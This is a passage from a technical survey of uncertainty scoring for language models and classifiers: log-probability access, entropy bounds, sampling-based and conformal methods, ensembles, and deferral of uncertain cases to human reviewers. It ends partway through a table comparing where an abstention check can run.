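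With reasoning off, the caller has to request the scores, which OpenAI's interface reference lists as an optional output. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's limit was 20 tokens per position. The feature has been unreliable in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 described server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives, and replies that gave the chosen token's log-probability with an empty list of alternatives. Software that sums entropy over an empty list gets zero, the same value as for complete certainty, so a check should treat missing scores as a reason to abstain.

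Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, for up to 20 tokens per position (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The evidence that it has since withdrawn them comes mostly from users. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, and a reply described this as intended for all 3.X models. An error message quoted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* supports that reply, and one user there reported losing log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5 too. Google Cloud's API reference still lists the log-probability fields, but that doesn't show that a given model fills them. A test request to each model, repeated after every update, is a better guide.

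Even when log-probabilities are available, those of a reasoning model's final answer usually measure little except how accurately the model copied its own conclusion. Once its reasoning has reached the answer 42, the model will usually write "42" with a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### The entropy that truncation hides

Suppose the interface returns the K most likely tokens at each position. The entropy of the full distribution, here in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p over every token, and the caller can add up only the first K terms. Let Q be the hidden probability, which is one minus the sum of the visible probabilities. The missing part of the entropy is largest when the hidden tokens share Q equally. If there are n hidden tokens, each has probability Q/n, and their n equal terms add up to

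ΔH_max = Q log₂(n/Q)

Moslonka and colleagues derive this bound for a model that samples only from its 50 most likely tokens, so n = 50 − K. The caller can also compute a lower bound. No hidden token can have a probability above p_K, that of the last visible token, so each hidden term is at least p log₂(1/p_K) and their sum is at least Q log₂(1/p_K). The table applies both bounds to two tokens, with K = 10 and n = 40.

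| | Confident token | Uncertain token |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Each of the next nine | 0.0011 | 0.05 |
| Hidden probability Q | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Visible entropy | 0.11 bits | 2.47 bits |
| Most that can be hidden | 0.002 bits | 1.53 bits |
| Least that can be hidden | 0.001 bits | 0.86 bits |
| True entropy | 0.11 bits | 3.34 to 4.00 bits |

Truncation loses almost nothing at the confident token but up to 1.5 bits at the uncertain one, which is the kind of token an abstention check most needs to measure. The loss can be even larger. Interfaces usually compute log-probabilities from the raw logits, before any sampling cutoff, so the hidden probability may be spread over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the maximum loss at the uncertain token rises from 1.5 to 3.9 bits.

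Truncated entropy usually still ranks uncertain tokens above confident ones, as it does here, but it can fail in extreme cases. If 50 tokens are equally likely at 0.02 each, the true entropy is 5.64 bits, but the top ten contribute only 1.13 bits, less than half the figure for the uncertain token in the table. Adding the minimum contribution of the hidden tokens, Q log₂(1/p_K), corrects the order using only the returned probabilities. Such flat distributions are probably rare. In 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the median hidden probability was below 0.0001 once ten tokens were visible.

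### Entropy production rate

An answer usually has several tokens, so the caller has to combine their entropies into one score. The entropy production rate (EPR) of an answer is the average truncated entropy of its tokens. If five tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 2.5, 0.1 and 0.2 bits, the EPR is 0.6 bits.

EPR is an average, so it can hide the one token that matters. If the same answer were part of a sentence with 20 more tokens at 0.1 bits each, its EPR would fall to 0.2. The weighted version, WEPR, therefore uses both the average and the largest contribution to the entropy by tokens of each rank from 1 to K. A logistic regression learns a weight for each of these numbers from answers labelled right or wrong. With K = 15 there are 31 weights, including a constant, and Moslonka and colleagues suggest that hundreds to thousands of labelled answers are a realistic number for fitting them.

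They tested both scores on four open models, with 15 log-probabilities per token. TriviaQA and WebQuestions contain short factual questions. The financial test used 50 questions about one 81-page company report. Each model answered them with and without the relevant pages, and the task was to detect the answers written without them. A language model labelled the answers as right or wrong and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. The comparison method, SelfCheckGPT, needs no probabilities. It draws ten more answers to the same question and measures how similar they are to the original. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent for EPR, WEPR and SelfCheckGPT, in that order.

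| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Financial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 74.6 / 82.0 / 79.0 | 62.5 / 64.8 / 59.3 | 81.0 / 82.8 / 64.2 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 78.2 / 85.4 / 71.4 | 65.2 / 66.6 / 65.0 | 91.0 / 93.6 / 79.7 |
| Falcon-3 (10B) | 75.4 / 84.1 / 70.1 | 68.2 / 73.2 / 65.8 | 82.8 / 89.3 / 67.6 |
| Ministral (8B) | 81.4 / 85.8 / 81.1 | 65.4 / 72.6 / 66.2 | 73.1 / 81.8 / 65.9 |

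EPR, which needs no training or extra calls, beat SelfCheckGPT in 10 of the 12 tests, and WEPR beat it in all 12. WEPR's regression was trained only on TriviaQA answers, and its average gain over EPR fell from 7 points on TriviaQA to 4 on WebQuestions, where no method did well. The financial results are the most encouraging, because an operator who feeds documents to a model wants to know when it has answered without the right document, but the test was small, with 50 questions on one report.

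Performance levelled off at around 8 to 10 log-probabilities per token, so a caller who can get 20 gains little from the second ten. This is consistent with the median token having little hidden probability. An interface that returns only five may reduce accuracy somewhat.

All four models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters and gave short answers. In longer text, an average over hundreds of tokens would probably depend more on wording and less on content. Moslonka and colleagues already found false alarms where the model was uncertain about phrasing rather than facts, especially in the first few tokens.

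### Scoring whole answers by their probability

A caller can also score an answer by the probability of generating it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.648, and the negative logarithm, 0.43, serves as an uncertainty score. Truncation doesn't affect this score, because it uses only the log-probability of each token the model produced.

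In Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, the score, called PRO, extends this to several answers. The method generates ten answers, drops those with a probability below a cutoff α, and computes

PRO = −ln p_K − Σ p_i ln(p_i/p_K), for i = 1 to K

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the answers kept, in descending order. The formula comes from the inequality used above for hidden tokens. Every answer outside the top K is at most as likely as p_K, so replacing each hidden term with the minimum gives a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. With K = 1 it reduces to the negative logarithm of the best answer's probability.

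In one example from the paper, Gemma-7B, an open model, had to name the sixth president of the United States. The correct answer, "John Quincy Adams", appears three times among the ten answers, each with probability 0.455, and "John Adams" appears once with 0.159. With α = 0.1, PRO is 0.40, compared with 0.79 for the best answer alone. When the model wrongly named the actress who played a character in the film *Black Mass*, PRO was 2.14, compared with 1.94 for the best answer alone. The gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers is therefore larger with PRO in these examples.

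The proof requires distinct answers, but the example calculation counts "John Quincy Adams" three times, so the four probabilities it keeps add up to 1.52. Counting the answer once gives a PRO of 1.36. The published score therefore partly measures how often the ten answers repeat one another. That may be a good reason for it to work, but the paper gives a different one.

Across five open models and three sets of factual questions, PRO had an average AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 71.5% for the best answer's probability alone. The nine extra answers therefore added 2.4 points, and tuning the cutoff α took about 100 labelled questions. The ten answers also came from diverse beam search, which looks for likely but differing answers and is rarely available through hosted interfaces. A caller who can see log-probabilities but has a small budget would lose little by using the probability of a single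 answer.

### Asking several times when only text comes back

A caller who gets only text can estimate probabilities by counting. If a model answers a question ten times and says "Canada" six times, "Russia" three times and "Norway" once, the agreement score is 0.6. This estimate is imprecise unless the caller takes many samples. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a caller would need 9,604 samples to be within one percentage point of the true probability with 95% confidence, and the same formula gives 96 samples for a margin of ten points. But a caller who abstains below a threshold needs only to rank the answers. In the paper's test on 2,000 questions with 20 samples each, the answers that Llama-2-7B repeated more often also had higher average probabilities.

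Sampling requires some randomness in the answers, which developers used to control with the temperature setting. OpenAI tells them to remove that setting too when reasoning is on, so they can't control how much the answers vary. That may matter, because the method by Su and colleagues worked best at a temperature of 0.75 and tended to do worse at higher settings.

Counting identical strings also understates agreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Semantic entropy instead groups answers that mean the same thing, usually using a second language model, and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90 (in natural logarithms), while ten answers in one group have an entropy of zero. The original version weights the groups by their answers' probabilities, but a simpler version uses only the counts, so it needs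 only the text of the answers.

Published results for semantic entropy disagree. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 61.8%, almost ten points lower than with the probability of a single answer. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found semantic entropy far better than log-probabilities. When models withheld a fixed share of their answers, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong with semantic entropy as the score, compared with 59% with average log-probability.

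Part of the gap probably comes from how the answers were drawn. Semantic entropy is designed for random samples, in which likely answers appear more often than unlikely ones. Nguyen and colleagues computed it from beam-search answers, whose frequencies needn't reflect the model's probabilities. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is therefore the better guide for a caller who uses ordinary sampling. None of these papers compares semantic entropy with EPR, so an operator who can compute both should test them on a few hundred labelled questions.

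Asking the model to state its confidence takes a single call. Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence ranks answers well, although it allows only a few acceptance levels. A related method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this score ranked answers better than average log-probability. The method requires access to that one probability, since a plain yes or no allows only two acceptance levels.

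The table lists what each method requires and how well it did. The AUROC figures come from different models and questions, so they are only roughly comparable between studies.

| Method | What the interface must return | Answers per question | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | About 10 log-probabilities per token | 1 | AUROC 63% to 91% |
| WEPR | The same, plus labelled answers for training | 1 | AUROC 65% to 94% |
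| Probability of the best answer | Log-probability of each generated token | 1 | AUROC 71.5% on average |
| PRO | Log-probability of each generated token | 10 | AUROC 73.9% on average |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 1, plus 10 for comparison | AUROC 59% to 81% |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and a model that compares meanings | 10 in the test by Nguyen and colleagues | AUROC 61.8% on average; 85% of withheld answers wrong in the test by Zhang and colleagues |
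| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | Median of 6 acceptance levels; ranked answers well |
| Conformal prediction from frequencies | Text | 20 to 30 | 2.2 answers per set at a 20% error limit |

### Conformal prediction from answer frequencies

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It scores how poorly each answer fits and drops those with scores worse than a threshold, which is set using labelled questions called the calibration set. Most versions for language models compute the score from probabilities, but Su and colleagues compute it from sampled answers.

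Suppose an operator has nine labelled questions, draws ten answers to each and scores an answer as one minus its frequency. The right answers score 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and infinity, where infinity means the right answer never came up. For an error limit α of 20%, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the eighth score, 0.7. In the example with 6 "Canada", 3 "Russia" and 1 "Norway", the answers score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the set of answers at or below the threshold is Canada and Russia. If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the sets contain the right answer at least 80% of the time.

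The operator can then answer when the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise pass the case to a person, along with the shortlist. But the 20% limit applies to all questions together. If 500 of 1,000 questions produce a single answer, as many as 200 of those answers could be wrong within that limit, which is an error rate of 40%. An operator who needs a limit on selective risk has to test the single-answer cases separately, with an upper bound like the one in the previous section.

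Frequencies from ten or twenty samples tie very often, so Su and colleagues add two terms to the score to separate tied answers. The first is the entropy of the sampled answers, which raises the score of every answer to a question when the sampled answers vary. The second is the similarity in meaning between an answer and the most frequent one, which lowers the score of close variants. With 20 samples and a 20% limit, these terms cut the average set on TriviaQA from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.3.

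In the main test, on Llama-2-13B, the frequency method's sets averaged 2.19 answers at a 20% error limit and 1.08 at a 30% limit. The best probability-based method averaged 2.25 and 1.21. When the sets were grouped by size, the worst-covered group at the 20% limit still contained the right answer 79% of the time, so the errors weren't concentrated in one group. On WebQuestions, which is harder, the frequency method needed an average of 5.33 answers to meet a 35% limit, compared with 4.54 for the best probability-based method.

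How low the error limit can usefully be set depends on what the model knows. If the right answer never appears in the samples for 25% of the calibration questions, those questions have infinite scores, and any limit below about 25% makes the threshold infinite too. The guarantee then holds only if the prediction set includes every possible answer, which makes the set useless. Drawing more samples helps when the model rarely gives the right answer, but not when it doesn't know it.

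### Training the model to abstain

A model trained to say "I don't know" makes the abstention decision itself, so the caller needs only its text. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to train this behavior with an external threshold. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on questions it got wrong, with "I don't know" as the target. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning and rewards a right answer with +1, abstaining with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. UCPO, a later reinforcement-learning method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

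Comparing such models is awkward because each one answers a different share of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower overall rate of wrong answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, though the second might do as well on its own best 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the coverage of each trained model, set the outside threshold to give the same coverage, and compared the selective risk. They then split the risk r at coverage c into parts:

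r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of answered questions. G_dis is the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all, so r₀ is 0.4, but it answers only 700. If 250 of the 300 withheld answers would have been wrong, G_dis is 250/300, or 0.83. The 700 answers given then include 150 errors, so the risk is 21.4%. If training also corrects 35 more of those answers than it makes wrong, G_ans is 35/700, or 0.05, and the risk falls to 16.4%.

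Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.3%, while a threshold on semantic entropy, applied to the original model, reached 84.6%. TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from G_ans, which averaged 5%, because the training also improved the model's answers.

That suggested training a model only for accuracy and using a threshold outside the model to decide when to abstain. The table gives the average risk, in percent, over the nine model-dataset pairs. Within each column, all methods answer the same share of questions. The probe in the last row is a small classifier that takes the model's internal features as input.

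| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstention | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy threshold | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy threshold | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe threshold | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

A caller of a hosted model can neither retrain it nor read its features, so only the row for the original model with semantic entropy applies. That method does better than R-Tuning and UCPO but worse than TruthRL by more than four points. A provider can also use the other methods, and combining accuracy training with a probe did best on average in all three columns. Its advantage over TruthRL was small and uneven. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the combination had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. It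 was clearly better on the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and slightly worse on the other two models.

The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that it lets an operator control the trade-off between coverage and error. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. An operator whose trained model answers 78% of questions with a 15% error rate has no setting that would lower that rate to 5%. An outside threshold can lower such a model's coverage further but can't make it answer questions it has learned to decline.

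Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but on Llama-3.1-8B it often made semantic entropy and the model's own probabilities much worse at ranking answers. A provider that updates a model to make it more accurate can therefore weaken a caller's confidence score.

### Confident errors

All of these methods depend on the model being uncertain or inconsistent when it is wrong, and a model that has learned a false fact is neither. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.99, ten samples will all give that answer 90% of the time, so the semantic entropy is zero and the conformal set contains only the wrong answer. EPR is also close to zero, and Moslonka and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not flag such errors. Training doesn't remove the problem. At the coverage that TruthRL produced, 27% of the model's answers were wrong on average.

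Errors can remain common even among the answers that seem most certain. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity, and kept only the 15% of answers with the lowest semantic entropy. Of those, 25% were wrong. Stricter thresholds and more samples from the same model can't do much about such errors, because the evidence that an answer is wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as a source document or a different model.

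## Ensemble disagreement and deferral to a human

A model that has learned a false fact repeats it every time it is asked, but a separately trained model may not have learned the same mistake. An ensemble takes advantage of this by running several models on the same input. An interface that returns only the average of their outputs hides how much they disagree. That information helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but it matters much less for choosing which answers to send to a person, because the averaged probability usually ranks errors about as well. Whether a person should take a case also depends on how often that person is wrong. Comparing the model's chance of error with the person's on each case requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

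### What averaging hides

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell describe the usual way to build a deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The developer trains several copies of a network, five by default, on the same data, giving each copy different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Training each copy on its own random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

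The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

Here p̄ is the average of the members' predictions, p_m is the prediction of member m, and M is the number of members. The first part is the members' average entropy, and the second, I, is the mutual information, which measures their disagreement. The table gives four pairs of members in a two-class task, with entropies in bits.

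| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.77, 0.23) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The first three pairs have the same average but differ in how much their members disagree. Labels can also be a poor guide to disagreement, because the third pair's members vote for different classes with nearly the same probabilities, while the fourth pair's members vote for the same class although one is nearly certain and the other is close to chance.

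The provider therefore has to compute each member's entropy before averaging, but it can return one extra number per input, the mutual information, instead of the members' outputs. The standard deviation of the members' probabilities is a simpler alternative. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the two measures ranked cases similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.98. Returning each member's top few classes is a poor substitute, because the lists may name different classes and the caller then can't compute the average exactly.

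### Which checks need the disagreement

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of 23 uncertainty methods. In one test, they kept the same trained ensembles but replaced mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all members choose the same top class. For a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting five sets of unfamiliar images fell from 90–95% to 80–88%. On ImageNet, it fell from 72–85% to 66–78%. The members chose the same class for most inputs, familiar or not, so most inputs scored zero. A caller who sees only each member's label would probably do no better, since this measure still uses probabilities when the labels differ.

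The choice of uncertainty measure hardly mattered for selective prediction. The benchmark ranks cases for this task by total uncertainty, which depends only on the averaged prediction, and the deep ensemble's area under the risk-coverage curve on CIFAR-10 was the same for all three measures. One of them is one minus the highest probability in the averaged prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* supports using that measure to refer errors to a human, because selective prediction works best when the uncertainty measure matches the loss the operator wants to reduce, here the error rate. In that paper too, mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the result may depend on the kind of unfamiliar input.

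In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to judge whether a thyroid nodule is malignant, and calibrated each one before averaging their probabilities. Their system sent an image to a radiologist if the mutual information was above a threshold or the averaged probability was in a middle range, and otherwise suggested a biopsy or no biopsy. On 5,000 images, it sent 31% to review and suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules. However, the averaged top probability and the variance between members both ranked errors better than the mutual information that the system used.

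The ensemble was much less useful on 614 images from another source. Its AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules fell from 94% to 79%, and it sent 84% of the images to review. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 31%, because the outside test used a stricter threshold, which only the half of the development images with the least disagreement could pass. Sending most unfamiliar images to review is still safer than answering confidently, but it saves radiologists little time.

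### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of five members takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, and leaving it on after training gives several predictions from one network. BatchEnsemble stores one shared set of weights and rescales it slightly for each member. A sub-ensemble duplicates only the last layers. The table gives results from Hofman and colleagues. The detection figures are AUROCs for unfamiliar images that are near to or far from the known classes. The last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected, where higher is better.

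| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far | ImageNet, selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2% / 91.2% | 77.7% / 77.9% | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1% / 92.8% | 78.3% / 82.0% | 0.935 |
| Dropout | 83.8% / 89.4% | 77.3% / 78.0% | 0.921 |
| BatchEnsemble | 87.5% / 90.5% | 75.1% / 76.1% | 0.912 |
| Sub-ensemble | 50.2% / 49.8% | 68.1% / 73.3% | 0.902 |

None of the three substitutes clearly improved on a single network, and the deep ensemble's gains were modest. The ImageNet networks started from the same published weights, which probably made them more alike than independently trained networks, so their results may understate what a full ensemble can do.

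Dropout and BatchEnsemble seem to fail as substitutes for a deep ensemble because their members are too similar. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured how much the members of CIFAR-10 ensembles disagreed on photographs of house numbers. The average disagreement was 0.277 for a deep ensemble, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. The AUROC for detecting those photographs was 92.4% for the deep ensemble, 89.3% for a single network, and between 88% and 89% for both substitutes. Zamyatin and colleagues used a small network trained briefly, and they acknowledge that BatchEnsemble's inventors got better results with larger networks trained for longer.

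Checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training, are a more promising substitute. They require no extra training, although the provider has to store and run them. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) compares each checkpoint's label with the final network's label and gives late disagreements more weight. If the label from checkpoint t of T differs, it adds (t/T)^k to the input's score, with k between 1 and 3 working best. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, an input on which checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 differ from the final label scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. An input on which only checkpoint 9 differs scores 0.81, so the system defers it first.

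The table gives each method's accuracy on the 80% of cases it kept. The figures come from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work. The deep ensembles had ten members.

| Dataset | MSP of one network | Deep ensemble | Checkpoints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 85.0% |
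| Food101 (dishes) | 87.1% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 87.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 89.7% |

Checkpoints came close to the deep ensemble using only labels, and beat it on cars. The comparison slightly favors checkpoints because it gave every method the same accuracy at full coverage, which removed the ensemble's usual accuracy gain. Ten checkpoints were enough when the system rejected at most 30% to 50% of inputs, but rejecting more required 25 to 50 checkpoints.

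These results concern the model's errors on familiar kinds of image. Rabanser describes the evidence for unfamiliar inputs as preliminary. One reason for doubt is that checkpoints from one training run usually settle around the same solution, so they differ less than separately trained networks, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). More varied ensemble members would not answer the objection by Li and colleagues that disagreement concerns which known label fits.

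### When the reviewer can be wrong

Chow's rule charges a fixed cost for abstaining, but a person who takes over a case can also make mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, e the chance that the reviewer would get this case wrong, and c the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer when

1 − p > e + c

If the reviewer is never wrong, this reduces to Chow's rule, with a threshold of 0.9 when an error costs as much as ten reviews. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. For cases the reviewer gets wrong 30% of the time, it falls to 0.6, because sending a case with p = 0.7 to the reviewer would add the cost of a review without reducing errors on average.

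Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that, without a review cost, the best system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of a deferral as a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed charge for consulting the expert.

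*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates the rule with melanoma. A model may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, and a confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its low confidence. A doctor who can run extra tests for some illnesses should get those cases even when the model is fairly confident.

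How good the probabilities have to be depends on what decides the referral.

| What decides the referral | What the score has to provide |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have time for the 200 least certain of 1,000 cases | A good ranking |
| The error rate among answered cases must stay below a limit | A good ranking, and labelled cases to set the threshold |
| Expected cost, with a reviewer equally reliable on every case | A calibrated p, or a good ranking and labelled cases that show the error rate at each score |
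| Expected cost, with a reviewer more reliable on some cases than others | A calibrated p, and an estimate of e for each kind of case |

A single threshold works for the first three situations, though setting it on rounded scores can produce ties, as with any abstention threshold. In the last situation, the system has to compare two probabilities on the same scale. The order of the model's scores isn't enough, because it may be right to keep a case at 0.7 and send one at 0.85 to the reviewer.

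### Learning to defer

An operator can estimate e from past reviews and apply the rule to an existing model. Learning to defer instead trains the model and the deferral decision together. Madras and colleagues do this with a training loss that counts the model's error when the model answers and the human's error when it defers. They proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every example. Their simplest version adds two thresholds to an existing yes/no model. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold, answers "yes" above the upper one, and defers to the person in between. They tested the method with simulated decision-makers, including biased and inconsistent ones, so the results show that it can adapt to a flawed reviewer but not how much it would help in a real clinic or court.

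Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the classifier as an extra class. During training, the loss rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" on examples that the expert got right. If training succeeds completely, the softmax output for each ordinary class is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right, and the output for "defer" is q/(1 + q). If the true class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the model defers.

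This design suits restricted interfaces because the decision arrives as an ordinary label, but the top class probability no longer measures confidence. In the example, the model's best answer has an output of 0.39 although it is right 70% of the time. A caller who also sees the "defer" score of 0.44 can recover the true figures by dividing each output by one minus that score, which gives 0.39/0.56, or 0.70, for the model and 0.44/0.56, or about 0.80, for the expert. A caller who receives only the top score, here the one for "defer", can recover the expert's reliability but not the model's.

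Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A linear model trained on both groups fits neither well, and comparing its confidence with the expert's can't fix this. With joint training, the model can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. With an unlimited model and enough data, separately trained confidence scores would lead to the same best rule. Either way, the developer needs records of human decisions on training cases, and a rule learned from one group of reviewers may not suit another.

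### A referral test on Pap smears

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, show that good ranking and good calibration don't always go together. They trained two small image models, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, on the Herlev dataset of 917 images of single cervical cells, 242 normal and 675 abnormal. In each of five rounds they held out a different fifth of the images for testing, and they calibrated each model on a separate part of the training data. The ensemble averaged the two models' probabilities and used the highest average as its confidence score. The table compares the ensemble with Swin-Tiny, the better single model.

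| | Swin-Tiny | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Total errors | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but the ensemble had the smaller area under the risk-coverage curve in all five rounds, as it ranked its errors lower by confidence. However, averaging increased the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. This is probably because averaging pulls probabilities towards the middle and both models were already underconfident before calibration. An operator with a fixed review budget should prefer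 the ensemble, but one who plugs p into the cost rule should first recalibrate the averaged output, which leaves the ranking unchanged in a two-class task.

Coverage before the first error overstates the evidence for the ensemble, because it depends on a single confident mistake. Swin-Tiny's came after about 168 images. The ensemble's roughly 668 error-free images would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.45%, even if the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance. The ensemble also missed four more abnormal cells, which is the more serious kind of error in screening, but the area under the curve counts both kinds of error equally. None of these rates would apply directly to a screening programme, where most cells are normal, because nearly three-quarters of the Herlev cells are abnormal.

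The referral score needed only the averaged probability. A caller who receives that average from a provider could run the same check.

### What a coarse score costs

Suppose a five-member ensemble classifies 1,000 cases, a reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong, and an error costs as much as 20 reviews. The system should then defer when the model's error rate is above 10%. The table splits the cases by the members' votes and by their average probability for the chosen class.

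| Votes | Averaged probability | Cases | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | Above 0.8 | 800 | 7 | 0.9% |
| 5 to 0 | Below 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 4 to 1 | Above 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 4 to 1 | Below 0.8 | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| 3 to 2 | Below 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

A caller who has the averaged probability defers every case where it is below 0.8. The reviewer gets 8 of the 160 deferred cases wrong and the model gets 9 of the rest wrong, so 17 errors get through. If each error counts as 20 reviews, the total loss is equivalent to 500 reviews (160 + 17 × 20).

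A caller who sees only the votes has to treat all cases with the same vote split as one group. The error rate is 2.0% for unanimous cases and 20% for 4-to-1 cases, so the caller defers every case without a unanimous vote. The workload falls to 140 reviews, but 24 errors remain, 17 from the model and 7 from the reviewer, and the total cost rises to 620. Forty of the reviews don't reduce errors, because the reviewer is no more accurate than the model on those cases. The ten errors in the second row are missed because all five members agreed on a class that none of them was sure of. A threshold on the votes could catch them only by sending all 1,000 cases to the reviewer, who would get 50 wrong.

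## Choosing where the check runs

A caller who sees only an ensemble's votes misses errors that the averaged probability, which the provider has, would have caught. A check that runs inside the provider's system, before truncation or rounding, avoids this loss and can return its decision without the underlying scores. But the provider doesn't know how serious an error is for each customer or what each customer's data look like, so a single threshold will be wrong for many of them. Most customers would probably do best with a check inside the provider's system, using a threshold calibrated on their own labelled cases, plus a simple input check on their side. If the interface returns the score that the check needs, the customer's own software can run the check about as well.

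| Where the check runs | What it can read | Who sets the threshold | What it reveals | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
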